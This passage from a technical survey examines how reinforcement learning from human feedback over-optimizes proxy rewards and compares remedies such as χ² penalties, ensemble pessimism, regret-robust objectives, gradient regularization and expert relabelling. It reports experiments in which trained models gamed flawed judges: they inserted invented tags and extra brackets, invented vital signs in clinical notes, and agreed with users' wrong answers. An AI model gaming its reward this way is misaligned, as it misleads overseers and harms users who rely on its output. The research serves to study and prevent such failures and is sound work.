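Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and C′ is the coverage coefficient of π′. The bound has the same form as the earlier one for χ² regularization with a reward model, but ε_n, which shrinks as the dataset grows, replaces the reward model's error.

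The term ε_n·√C′ is statistical error, which reflects how uncertain the reward of π′ remains given the data. It is larger when the reference policy rarely gives the responses that π′ favours. The bias, β·C′, comes from the penalty, which would keep the trained policy from matching π′ even if the reward estimate were perfect. The last term, ε_n²/β, bounds overoptimization, which is how much the trained policy can gain from reward-estimate errors in its favour. This term grows as β shrinks.

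Setting β = ε_n/√C′ makes all three terms equal to ε_n·√C′. Halving the bound then requires four times as many comparisons. Getting the same bound against a policy with a coefficient of 100 requires 50 times as many comparisons as against a policy with a coefficient of 2.

### Why it holds

The proof treats χPO as a form of reward modelling. The trained policy's implicit reward is r̂ = β·φ(w). Minimizing the χPO loss fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, with the implicit rewards of the policies in the class as candidates. Realizability ensures that one candidate matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. Standard results then show that r̂ accurately predicts reward differences, on average, between pairs of responses from the reference policy.

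The central lemma is that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the penalty that defines it. To see why, differentiate the penalized objective with respect to the probability of one response. The result is r̂ − β·φ(w), which is zero by definition, for every response. Moving probability around therefore brings no first-order gain, and because the objective is concave, there is no better policy anywhere. Without ever running reinforcement learning, χPO thus produces a policy that maximizes

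E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ² − β·KL.

The rest of the argument is the same as for χ² regularization with a reward model. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, the penalty grows faster than the possible reward error, so the error can exceed the penalty by at most a term of order ε_n²/β.

The published proof uses the incorrect inequality KL ≤ χ²/2. It fails for the shift from 50% to 70%, where the KL is 0.082 and χ²/2 is 0.080. Using the correct inequality, KL ≤ χ², changes only a constant.

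### What the guarantee requires

The bound is far too loose for developers to use in estimating how much data they need. With Huang and colleagues' explicit constants, a small KL weight and the best β, it is about 68·ε_n·√C′. If R = 1, V = 2, δ = 0.05 and the comparison policy has a coefficient of 2, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 takes about 740 million comparisons, even when the class contains only two policies. Counting every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy raises this to about 2 × 10¹⁸. Neural networks usually generalize far better than such counts suggest, so the useful part of the theorem is how the bound depends on C′ and n.

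The factor e^(2R) sharply increases the data needed when the reward range is wide. With V = 2R, going from R = 1 to R = 3 multiplies the required data by about 27,000. This happens because choices barely distinguish between large reward gaps. A response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%. Huang and colleagues call this an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

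Theorem 3.1 assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't apply to the setting of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem, which requires proxy rewards with no upper limit. One can't approximate a heavy tail by choosing a very large R either, because the data requirement already contains a factor of about 10¹⁷⁴ at R = 100. χPO's guarantee concerns a different failure, ordinary estimation error where data are scarce.

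The theorem also defines what is good by people's choices. If annotators consistently favour flattering answers, flattery is part of the "true" reward, and a policy incurs no regret for flattering.

The assumption about V seems close to assuming the conclusion, since it prevents any policy in the class from having a density ratio far above V/β. Huang and colleagues reply that the assumption is mild for χPO. The target policy, which realizability requires the class to contain, satisfies it with V = 2R, so one could in principle discard every policy that violates it and keep the target. This is impossible under a KL penalty, because the target itself can have density ratios near exp(R/β). In practice, though, checking the condition means comparing every pair of responses under every policy.

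A variant called χ²-RLHF avoids V altogether. It fits an ordinary reward model and then runs reinforcement learning with a χ² penalty. It needs no KL term because nothing has to be inverted. The penalty on a response is β·w/(1 + ηw) instead of β·w, where η is a small smoothing constant, so a few very large ratios can't dominate an average over a limited number of prompts. With η = β/(8R), the penalty levels off at 8R, which is still eight times the largest possible reward.

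The best β again depends on the unknown C′, and setting β proportional to ε_n instead weakens the bound to ε_n·C′. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a class built from bounded reward functions, some β achieves the better rate against every policy, but they don't know how to find that β from data.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler remedy is to keep the DPO loss and add a supervised term that raises the probability of the reference policy's responses. Several groups proposed versions of this in 2024, with their own guarantees. This approach is also pessimistic, because it aims to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. This is hard to solve when the policy is a language model, so the derivation reverses the order, first finding the reward function under which the best policy gains least and then taking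 the best policy for that function.

Reversing the order is valid if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Networks of a fixed architecture generally don't form such a set. Huang and colleagues show that the method can fail without convexity, using the same two prompts as in their lower bound for KL. If neither rare response appears in the data, the policies for the two candidate reward functions fit the preferences equally well. They also score the same on the supervised term, since the two policies differ only by swapping two equally likely responses. No weight on that term can break the tie, and the regret may again shrink only like 1/ln n.

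The method would do much better in the four-response example if the set of candidates were convex, meaning that it also included all weighted averages of the two functions. The supervised term would then select the even average, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy earns 0.50, while the policy for the wrong candidate earns 0.03. The counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method does badly in practice, because a large network may well be able to represent something close to that average.

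### Preferences that no reward function explains

Everything so far assumes that a reward function explains people's choices. Real preferences can be cyclic. A majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards reproduces that. A common goal is then the minimax winner, the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. For a perfect three-way cycle, it picks each response a third of the time.

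Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of the minimax winner is no longer enough. They construct two problems with different preferences, each with a minimax winner whose density ratio is at most 2. For any algorithm and any amount of data, the best challenger wins on average at least 53% of comparisons with the trained policy in at least one of the problems.

To see how this can happen, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each, and people are indifferent between them. A third response, D, never appears in the data. It always beats one of the two and loses to the other 75% of the time, but the developers don't know which is which. Whichever response beats D is a minimax winner, and its density ratio is only 2. Comparisons of A with B give no information about D, so the best hedge is to give all three responses equally often. Some challenger then still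 wins 58% of the time. This couldn't happen if people's choices were based on a reward function, because indifference between A and B would then mean that D does equally well against both.

As a partial remedy, Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO based on self-play. It first fits a model of how often one response beats another. In each round, it scores responses by their predicted margin over the current policy's responses. It then updates the policy using the mixed penalty and a term that keeps the policy near the previous round's. The output is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. The guarantee requires that whenever some challenger beats the trained policy, a challenger that the data cover well beats it by nearly as much. This condition is stronger than requiring the data to cover the winner, but weaker than requiring them to cover every policy. The condition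 fails in the example with D because no covered response can substitute for D.

### Ratings and unknown data sources

Two methods from 2026 relax different requirements of χPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDPO, which uses data on both which response was preferred and how much better it was. RDPO subtracts a multiple of this rating gap from the margin in the DPO loss, so training pushes the two responses further apart when the gap is large. A parameter β₁ sets how much weight the ratings get.

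With a suitable β₁, the regret is at most of order √(C_max · min(E_pref, E_rating)). E_pref is the mean squared error of the reward differences learned from preferences alone, E_rating is that of the differences given by the ratings, and C_max is the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy in the class. Good ratings therefore reduce the error and bad ones do limited harm, but the policy can still drift to where there is little data. Viano and colleagues show that adding a χ² term replaces C_max with the coverage coefficient of the best policy. They must assume, as Huang and colleagues do, that the data come from the reference policy, and the weight on the χ² term depends on the best policy's coefficient, which is unknown. They also observe that χ² regularization can make training numerically unstable.

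Ratings can also remove the bound's exponential dependence on the reward range. A second method, ML-RDPO, fits preferences and ratings jointly and treats the rating gaps as the true gaps plus normal noise of variance v. Its bound contains the smaller of R² + v and e^R·R², the factor in a bound based on preferences alone. For R = 5 and v = 1, the factor falls from about 3,700 to 26. The improvement depends on unbiased ratings, since the analysis does not account for an evaluator that consistently overrates the same kind of answer.

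A more basic mismatch arises when the responses in the data come from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains answers from many language models, including GPT-4. The χ² penalty then measures the distance from π_ref, while the reward estimate is accurate near a different distribution whose probabilities the developers can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain pessimism from disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

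1. Split the preference data into L separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each, using small add-on sets of weights for the same base model.
2. Shift the loss so that each policy infers smaller reward gaps from sparse data. A response that won 3 of 4 comparisons gets an estimated lead of 0 instead of 1.10, while one that won 30 of 40 gets 0.92.
3. Give each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts them on the same scale, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

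A response becomes common under the combined policy only if every member policy gives it a high probability, and a chance error in one part of the data is unlikely to recur in all the others. Exact sampling draws responses from one member and accepts each with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the others. This is slow when the members differ, so Barla and colleagues use a faster token-by-token approximation in their larger experiments.

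Their regret bound grows with √C′, where C′ now measures coverage by whatever distribution produced the data, and it holds without knowledge of C′ or that distribution. But they prove it only for the tabular case, in which the algorithm learns about each prompt and response separately. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. For that many responses, the theorem requires more than 7,500 policies, whereas two or three worked best in the experiments.

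PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any method of this kind can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

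## The case for correcting the reward instead of strengthening the penalty

χPO and PEPO both hold a policy back where data are scarce. Wang and colleagues would rather change what the policy is trained to maximize, and they call KL control a "last-resort hedge".

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. The KL-penalized optimum then gives them in the ratio exp((r̂₁ − r̂₂)/β). *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the reward model scores the worse response higher, the optimum favours that response at every β. A stronger penalty weakens this preference but never reverses it. A χ² penalty can't reverse it either, since its density ratios also rise with proxy reward.

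### Two arguments against relying on a penalty

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average reward error on the training data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist with the regularization that RLHF uses.

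Suppose the reference policy gives a useless response once in a million times. That response has a true reward of 0, and every other response has a true reward of 1. The reward model is wrong only about the useless response, which it scores 3, so its average absolute error under that policy is three millionths. At β = 0.1, optimizing against this reward model multiplies the odds of the useless response by e²⁰ ≈ 485 million, and the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time. The KL is then about 13.8 nats. A KL limit of 1 nat would have kept the useless response to about 9.5%, so the example is stronger evidence against a fixed coefficient than against a tight KL limit.

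Developers may want the penalty to keep a model close to what trusted people would do, but the reference policy is only a learned prediction of that behavior. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if the predictor is Bayesian, a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent.

A Bayesian predictor averages over hypotheses about how people behave, and in an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out many of them. If it gives one hypothesis a weight of v, the probability it assigns to any text is at least v times the probability under that hypothesis. A policy that follows the hypothesis from then on therefore has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/v) nats from the predictor, however long the text becomes. With v = 1/1,000, the limit is about 6.9 nats for a whole conversation or a year of work, even if the trusted people would never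 behave as the hypothesis predicts.

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem plausibly matters in practice, though they considered the systems of the time too weak to show exactly the predicted failure. The earlier bound on loss relative to the reference policy still holds here, but it becomes weak if the behaviours the predictor can't rule out are so bad that true reward has a heavy lower tail.

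### Hedging against regret

Wang and colleagues treat the proxy reward as one of many plausible reward functions. For each prompt, they consider every reward function whose absolute differences from the proxy add up to at most δ over all responses. (They begin with probability distributions over reward functions, within a given Wasserstein distance of the proxy, but a policy's average reward depends only on the mean of such a distribution.) They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which for a policy π is

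δ + max_i (r̂_i − δ·π_i) − Σ_i π_i·r̂_i.

In the worst case, a single response's true reward is δ higher than its proxy reward. The best achievable reward then rises by δ, but the policy gains only δ times the probability it gives that response. The main concern is therefore a response that the policy rarely gives despite its high proxy reward.

The solution gives every response except the best-scoring one probability (r̂_i − t)/δ if its score is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The best-scoring response gets the remaining probability. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more responses share the probability.

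Standard robust optimization maximizes the worst-case reward instead of minimizing the worst-case regret. Here it maximizes the average proxy reward minus δ times the largest probability of any response. If two responses score 1 and 0.5 and δ = 1, standard robust optimization splits the probability evenly, while the regret criterion gives 75% to the higher-scoring response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret criterion yields at least as much true reward as the standard one.

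A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training algorithm works with small groups of sampled responses. It adds a bonus to each response's proxy reward, with larger bonuses for responses that score well but have a low probability. The algorithm has no KL penalty, but it measures the KL and raises δ as the KL grows, assuming that reward errors grow with distance from the reference.

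Wang and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter model, using a proxy that agreed with a stronger "gold" reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward over the starting model, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Method | Highest gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
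| Regret criterion, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO alone | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO alone | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Several reward models, less their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The regret criterion did best, but the comparison did not include a run with a tuned KL penalty, the most relevant alternative. Wang and colleagues also tuned their settings using the stronger reward model, which a developer may not have. At 32 nats, the bound allows a loss of 8σ relative to the reference policy, so closeness to the reference guaranteed almost nothing in these runs.

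The theory's objective omits the reference policy, and the four-response example shows why this is a weakness. There the proxy overrates the rare bad response by 1 and underrates the rare good one by 1, so δ = 2 is just large enough to include the true reward. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the rare bad response 75% of the time and the decent one 25%. Its average true reward is 0.125, well below the reference policy's 0.30. The decent response makes up half the data, but the objective gives it no extra weight for that. With a very large δ, the ideal policy would give every possible text the same probability, so a language model would produce gibberish. Actual training starts from the reference policy, which helps keep the trained policy close to it, but the theory doesn't account for this.

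### A worst case over correlated rewards

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the reference policy's responses, and they train against the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

Their result has a short derivation when each prompt gets a single response. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals ρ times the proxy reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times some unknown component that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be the trained policy's average proxy reward on this scale. The density ratio minus 1 also splits into two parts, one proportional to the proxy reward and a remainder of size √(χ² − g²). In the worst case, the unknown component points exactly against the remainder,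 so

gain in true reward ≥ ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

Allowing for a wrong reward has thus led back to a χ² penalty, except that the penalty disappears when the density ratio is 1 plus a multiple of the rescaled proxy reward, because then χ² = g². The true reward is then certain to rise by ρ·g. This matches the earlier estimate that a small step gains ρ·σ_true·√(2·KL), since χ² is close to 2·KL for small changes. The multiple can grow only until some density ratio reaches zero, because ratios can't be negative.

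In the four-response example, the correlation is 0.41. The policy that maximizes the worst-case gain gives the decent response 83% of the time and the rare bad one 17%, for a true reward of 0.42. The χ² penalty with the best β produces the same policy, but choosing that β required knowing the true reward. Here, any assumed correlation between 0 and about 0.93 leads to this policy.

The assumed correlation mattered much more in the experiments. In a simulated garden where an agent should water tomatoes, the reference policy had a true reward of 5.96. Training with an assumed correlation between 0.2 and 0.6 gave true rewards between 6.7 and 8.2, but assuming 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 gave about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value, and they picked the one with the best worst-case result.

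They also ran an RLHF test, with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Their method raised true reward from 15.97 to 16.32. An earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalizes √χ² without the exemption, reached 16.51. The newer method did much better in the worst case, at −0.10 against −1.84, but it is trained on the worst case. In a simulated pandemic, the newer method ended above the reference policy in true reward and the earlier method ended below it. The robust objective therefore seems to improve the worst case, but sometimes achieves less true reward than the earlier method.

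### Flat regions of the reward

A third correction relies on the shape of the errors. When a reward model overrates an odd string or a formatting trick, a slight change to the response often removes the extra score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore steers training away from sharp peaks by maximizing

E_π[r̂] − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength.

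The argument depends on true reward changing little between similar responses. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most *a* between two similar responses, while the proxy reward differs by more than *K*, where *K* > *a*. The reward model must then be wrong about that pair. If such pairs make up a share *p* of the pairs that the policy generates, the reward model's average log loss on the policy's pairs exceeds the lowest possible value by at least 2·(σ(*K*) − σ(*a*))²·*p*, where σ is the logistic function. Small gradients favour flat maxima, where such pairs are rarer.

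The proof of the last step assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Text doesn't fit that assumption, so the case for language models rests mainly on experiments. The method also can't detect a flat error, such as a reward model overrating all long answers by about the same amount, because there is no sharp peak to avoid.

To regularize the gradient, the algorithm computes it, moves the weights a tiny step along it, computes it again and uses the difference. This adds little time, because generating responses takes far longer than updating the weights. The researchers tested the method on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano both providing the preferences and judging the results. A 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a tuned KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For two smaller models,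 gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by less than 2 percentage points.

### Why reference resets beat a weaker penalty

The same researchers ran the reference-reset experiments mentioned at the start. In theory, five rounds at β = 0.3, with a reset after each, should end at the same policy as one long round at β = 0.06.

They compared these two settings by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. The penalized optimum is unique, so the difference in gold reward means that at least one run had not reached it.

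With tuned coefficients, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62% to 78% for this model, from 69% to 76% for a second, and from 54% to 70% for a third. The share hardly changed for a fourth model, at about 82%. A weaker penalty doesn't explain the gains, because no fixed coefficient matched the resets. A schedule that lowered β to β/i in round i but kept the original reference improved on a fixed β, but it didn't match the resets either, even though it has the same ideal optimum as they do after every round.

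The researchers' explanation is that each round leads to a flatter region. After a reset, the gradient norm jumps while the proxy reward climbs, then falls once the proxy reward levels off. The reward model's loss on the current policy's responses falls along with the gradient norm, so the next round starts where the reward model is more accurate. Longer rounds worked better, as expected under this explanation. Resets made little difference to DPO, and the researchers tentatively suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks.

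Part of the mismatch may also come from the penalty that the code applied, rather than from the path of training. The runs put the KL estimate into the loss instead of the reward and used the TRL library's standard estimate, which for each token is exp(z) − z − 1, where z = ln π_ref − ln π. Its average gradient is that of the forward KL. The optimum under a forward KL penalty is β·π_ref/(λ − r̂) for some constant λ, not an exponential tilt, so repeating the optimization k times isn't equivalent to dividing β by k.

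Results about the ideal policy π_β may not describe what training produces. The reset runs also differ from the penalty experiment of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score depended only on the policy's KL. Bounds for a KL budget still hold, but they apply equally to good and bad policies at the same KL.

### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

Developers can also use some expert labels to correct the reward before they optimize it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* examines which outputs experts should label when a cheap judge, such as a language model, scores outputs. Labels on typical outputs of the reference policy rarely reveal errors that affect only rare outputs.

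The paper measures regret on the KL-regularized objective with the true reward, and bounds it by

M · Var(r* − r̂) / (2β).

Here r̂ is the repaired reward, and the variance is taken over the distribution the labelled outputs are drawn from. M is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy on the path from the repaired optimum to the true optimum to its probability under the labelling distribution. A good labelling distribution therefore has to cover whatever the trained model might produce.

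Envelope sampling chooses the distribution that minimizes M in the worst case. For each output, it takes the highest probability that training on any plausible reward would give it, and it samples in proportion to those values. Plausible rewards are those close to the current judge's scores. If their distance from those scores is suitably limited, this leads to a simple procedure:

1. Train a model against the flawed judge.
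2. Sample outputs from that model, and keep each one with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain, and use the labels to repair the judge.
4. Train the original model against the repaired judge.

In a simple theoretical model, K equally likely bad outputs have a total probability of ε under the reference policy, and labelling an output corrects only that output. Finding the errors then takes on the order of K·ln(K)/ε labels when sampling from the reference policy, compared with K·ln(K) when sampling from the envelope.

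A test on trivia questions came close to this ratio. A user first said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after optimization against the judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the reference policy's answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope brought it down to 2.1%. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the reference policy. The test was unusually clean because each question had only two possible answers and a label corrected the judge exactly.

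In the second, more realistic experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and GPT-5.6 Terra provided the true reward in place of physicians.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
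|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge repaired with reference-policy notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge repaired with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Choosing the right eight notes prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. This evidence suggests that the corrected reward mainly limited quality loss relative to the reference policy, much as a good penalty would. The method also assumes KL-regularized training throughout, so it supplements the penalty rather than replacing it.

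### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

The case for removing the KL penalty is strongest when a program can check the answer, because the proxy reward is then close to the true one. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the penalty so that the model can move further from its starting point. Kimi K2's developers kept it to keep training stable. Wang and colleagues also list Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scaled up reasoning with ordinary PPO and rule-based rewards, as a system without the penalty. DAPO dropped it for similar reasons. A middle course is to keep the penalty but reset the reference model. The developers who first proposed this for language models wanted to stop the KL term from dominating the reward as the model moved away from the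 reference.

The gradient-regularization experiments suggest that this choice depends on the reward. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for two model sizes. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer and its format or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged correctness.

| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
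|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program provided the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the judge provided it, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems if trained without regularization. The smaller model learned to get higher rewards from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags. The researchers didn't tune the KL coefficient for these tasks, so the penalty might do better than it does in the table.

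Even a program that checks answers can be an imperfect reward. On a harder set of problems, a model trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but got worse on most of the harder ones. Its overall accuracy reached 54.8%, compared with 57.6% under gradient regularization. The program marked no answers wrongly, but the model improved where reward was easiest to gain, at the expense of other questions.

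### Errors that nobody modelled

A corrected reward is still a proxy, which is the main objection to this approach. Each correction targets the errors its designers had in mind. Gradient regularization addresses sharp peaks, envelope sampling assumes the judge is roughly right, and the regret criterion can leave most of the probability on an overrated response if that response has the highest score. The bound on loss relative to the reference policy doesn't depend on the reward model, so it also covers errors nobody anticipated.

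Most of the corrections still use some measure of distance from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues arrive at a χ² term, envelope sampling relies on a KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues use KL to decide how far to trust the proxy. The disagreement is therefore about how much to rely on distance to prevent overoptimization.

He et al. propose a compromise for image generators, applying the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. They compare the share of the batch that each image beats on the proxy reward with its average share on two other reward models that take little compute to run. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% on the others is suspect. In their experiments, penalizing only the most suspect 10% or so was enough to prevent reward hacking. They also update the reference model periodically so that it doesn't hold back progress.

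A selective penalty protects less against unforeseen errors than a KL budget over all outputs. If all three reward models overrate the same kind of image, the scores look reliable and training can make such images common without any penalty, whereas the KL budget would still limit how common they become.

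## Which divergence controls which tails

A KL budget limits proxy inflation even from errors that nobody foresaw, but not once those errors have a heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues left open whether another regularizer would do better. Huang and colleagues proposed χ² for a different problem, scarce data, so their results don't settle the question. A χ² budget limits inflation if the tail is light enough for the reward error to have finite variance under the reference policy, but it fails, as KL does, if the variance is infinite.

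### Matching divergences to moments

Write X for the reward error of a response and w for its density ratio. Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[X] − E_ref[X] = E_ref[(w − 1)(X − E_ref[X])]

≤ √χ² · σ_error.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87. If only the KL divergence were capped, the average error could rise without limit.

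Hölder's inequality extends this to other orders. A power divergence of order α > 1 limits E_ref[w^α], which amounts to limiting the Rényi divergence of the same order. Let m = α/(α − 1), and write (X − s)₊ for the amount by which the error exceeds some level s, or zero if it doesn't. Then for any s,

E_π[X] ≤ s + E_ref[w · (X − s)₊] ≤ s + (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_ref[(X − s)₊^m])^(1/m).

The last factor is finite if the upper tail has a finite moment of order m. As α grows, m falls towards 1, so stronger divergences control heavier tails. The KL row of the table comes from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality instead.

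| What the budget limits | What the error's upper tail needs | Power-law tails x^(−a) covered | Is e^(−√x) covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | A finite exponential moment | None | No |
| Order 1.5 | A finite third moment | a > 3 | Yes |
| χ² (order 2) | A finite variance | a > 2 | Yes |
| Order 3 | A finite moment of order 1.5 | a > 1.5 | Yes |
| Order α | A finite moment of order α/(α − 1) | a > α/(α − 1) | Yes |
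| Largest density ratio | A finite mean | a > 1 | Yes |

These conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) study models that must perform well when the data change, but the same mathematics applies with the reward error in place of a model's loss. They prove that the Hölder bound with the best choice of s equals the largest average that any distribution within the budget can reach. If the required moment is infinite, so is that average, however small the budget.

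Agrawal and Horel (2020) give the general theory in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*. For each divergence, they define a counterpart of log E_ref[e^(λX)] that determines the best possible bound and whether any useful bound exists.

Bobkov and Duggal (2025), in *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers*, prove that inflation vanishes as the budget shrinks whenever the moment in the table is finite. For divergences of order between 1 and 2, inflation at small budgets is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence. KL also gives a square-root bound at small budgets if the errors have a finite exponential moment, but such a bound holds at every budget only if the errors are sub-Gaussian.

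### Power-law tails

The threshold construction that defeats KL also works as a test for χ². Take an error with tail x^(−a), and raise the total probability of errors above t from t^(−a) to 10/t. The average error rises by about 10a/(a − 1), which doesn't depend on t. The cost in χ² is roughly the square of the new probability divided by the old one:

χ² ≈ (10/t)² / t^(−a) = 100 · t^(a−2).

| Tail | Rise in average error | KL at t = 10⁴ | KL at t = 10⁶ | χ² at t = 10⁴ | χ² at t = 10⁶ |
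|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁻³ | 15 | 0.020 | 0.0003 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| x⁻² | 20 | 0.011 | 0.00015 | 100 | 100 |
| x^(−1.5) | 30 | 0.006 | 0.00008 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With the x⁻³ tail, extreme exploits require a large χ² divergence. The error's standard deviation is only 0.87, so no policy can raise its mean by 15 with a χ² below 300.

With the x^(−1.5) tail, χ² behaves like KL. As the threshold t rises, the same inflation requires a smaller χ² divergence, only 0.001 at t = 10¹⁰. If true reward has finite variance, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound also keeps its average close to the reference policy's level, so catastrophic Goodhart occurs under a limit on χ² too.

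The x⁻² tail is the borderline case. Raising the average error by 10 using a single threshold takes a χ² near 100, whatever the threshold. But the variance is infinite, so a policy that spreads the increase over many levels of error can in theory inflate the reward without limit at a fixed χ². If the policy uses errors up to T, the relevant variance grows only like 2 ln T, so raising the average error by 10 with a χ² of 0.01 would require errors of about e⁵⁰⁰⁰. No reward model produces errors that large, so χ² still protects against this tail in practice.

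Real scores have a maximum, so their variance is always finite, but it may be too large for χ² to give a useful bound. If errors with an x^(−1.5) tail are capped at 10⁶, their standard deviation is about 63, and a χ² of 1 allows inflation of up to about that much. Raising the cap to 10¹⁰ multiplies the standard deviation by 10. Developers who want a guarantee from χ² therefore need to estimate the error's variance, most of which may come from a few responses they have never sampled.

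### Tails between exponential and power-law

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for Rényi budgets that covers many heavy tails, though not power laws. They assume that rewards are sub-Weibull, which means that for some constants K and θ,

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ).

Setting θ = 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails, and θ = 1 gives exponential ones. When θ < 1, the condition allows heavy tails such as e^(−√x), for which θ = ½.

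Their randomized selector shows that expected value can keep growing while KL stays small. Suppose the values have tail e^(−√x), and the selector picks the largest of n values with probability 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. With a million values, its KL divergence from a random choice is 0.74 nats, and its expected value is about 15 higher. With 10¹² values, the KL is 0.84 nats and the gain is about 29. The Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 8.6 to 21 nats, so a fixed limit on that divergence would rule the selector out once n is large enough.

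The optimal policy under a Rényi budget also differs from the exponentially tilted one. Unless the budget is large enough to give only top-scoring responses, Zhang and colleagues show that the policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (r̂(x,y) − t)₊^(1/(α−1)),

where t is a threshold that depends on the budget. Bobkov and Duggal derive the same form for a penalty. At order 2, the density ratio grows in proportion to the score above the threshold, as in the earlier χ² solution. A response 100 points above the threshold then gains 100 times as large a factor as one that is 1 point above it. At order 1.5 the factor is 10,000 times as large, and at order 3 it is 10 times as large. Exponential tilting with β = 1 would make it e⁹⁹ times as large.

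High scores have less influence because the density ratio grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with limiting the influence of extreme scores, but the truncation removes low-scoring responses, those below the threshold.

Their main guarantee, Theorem 5.2, holds for every order above 1. If the reward minus its reference average is sub-Weibull with scale K, then for every policy

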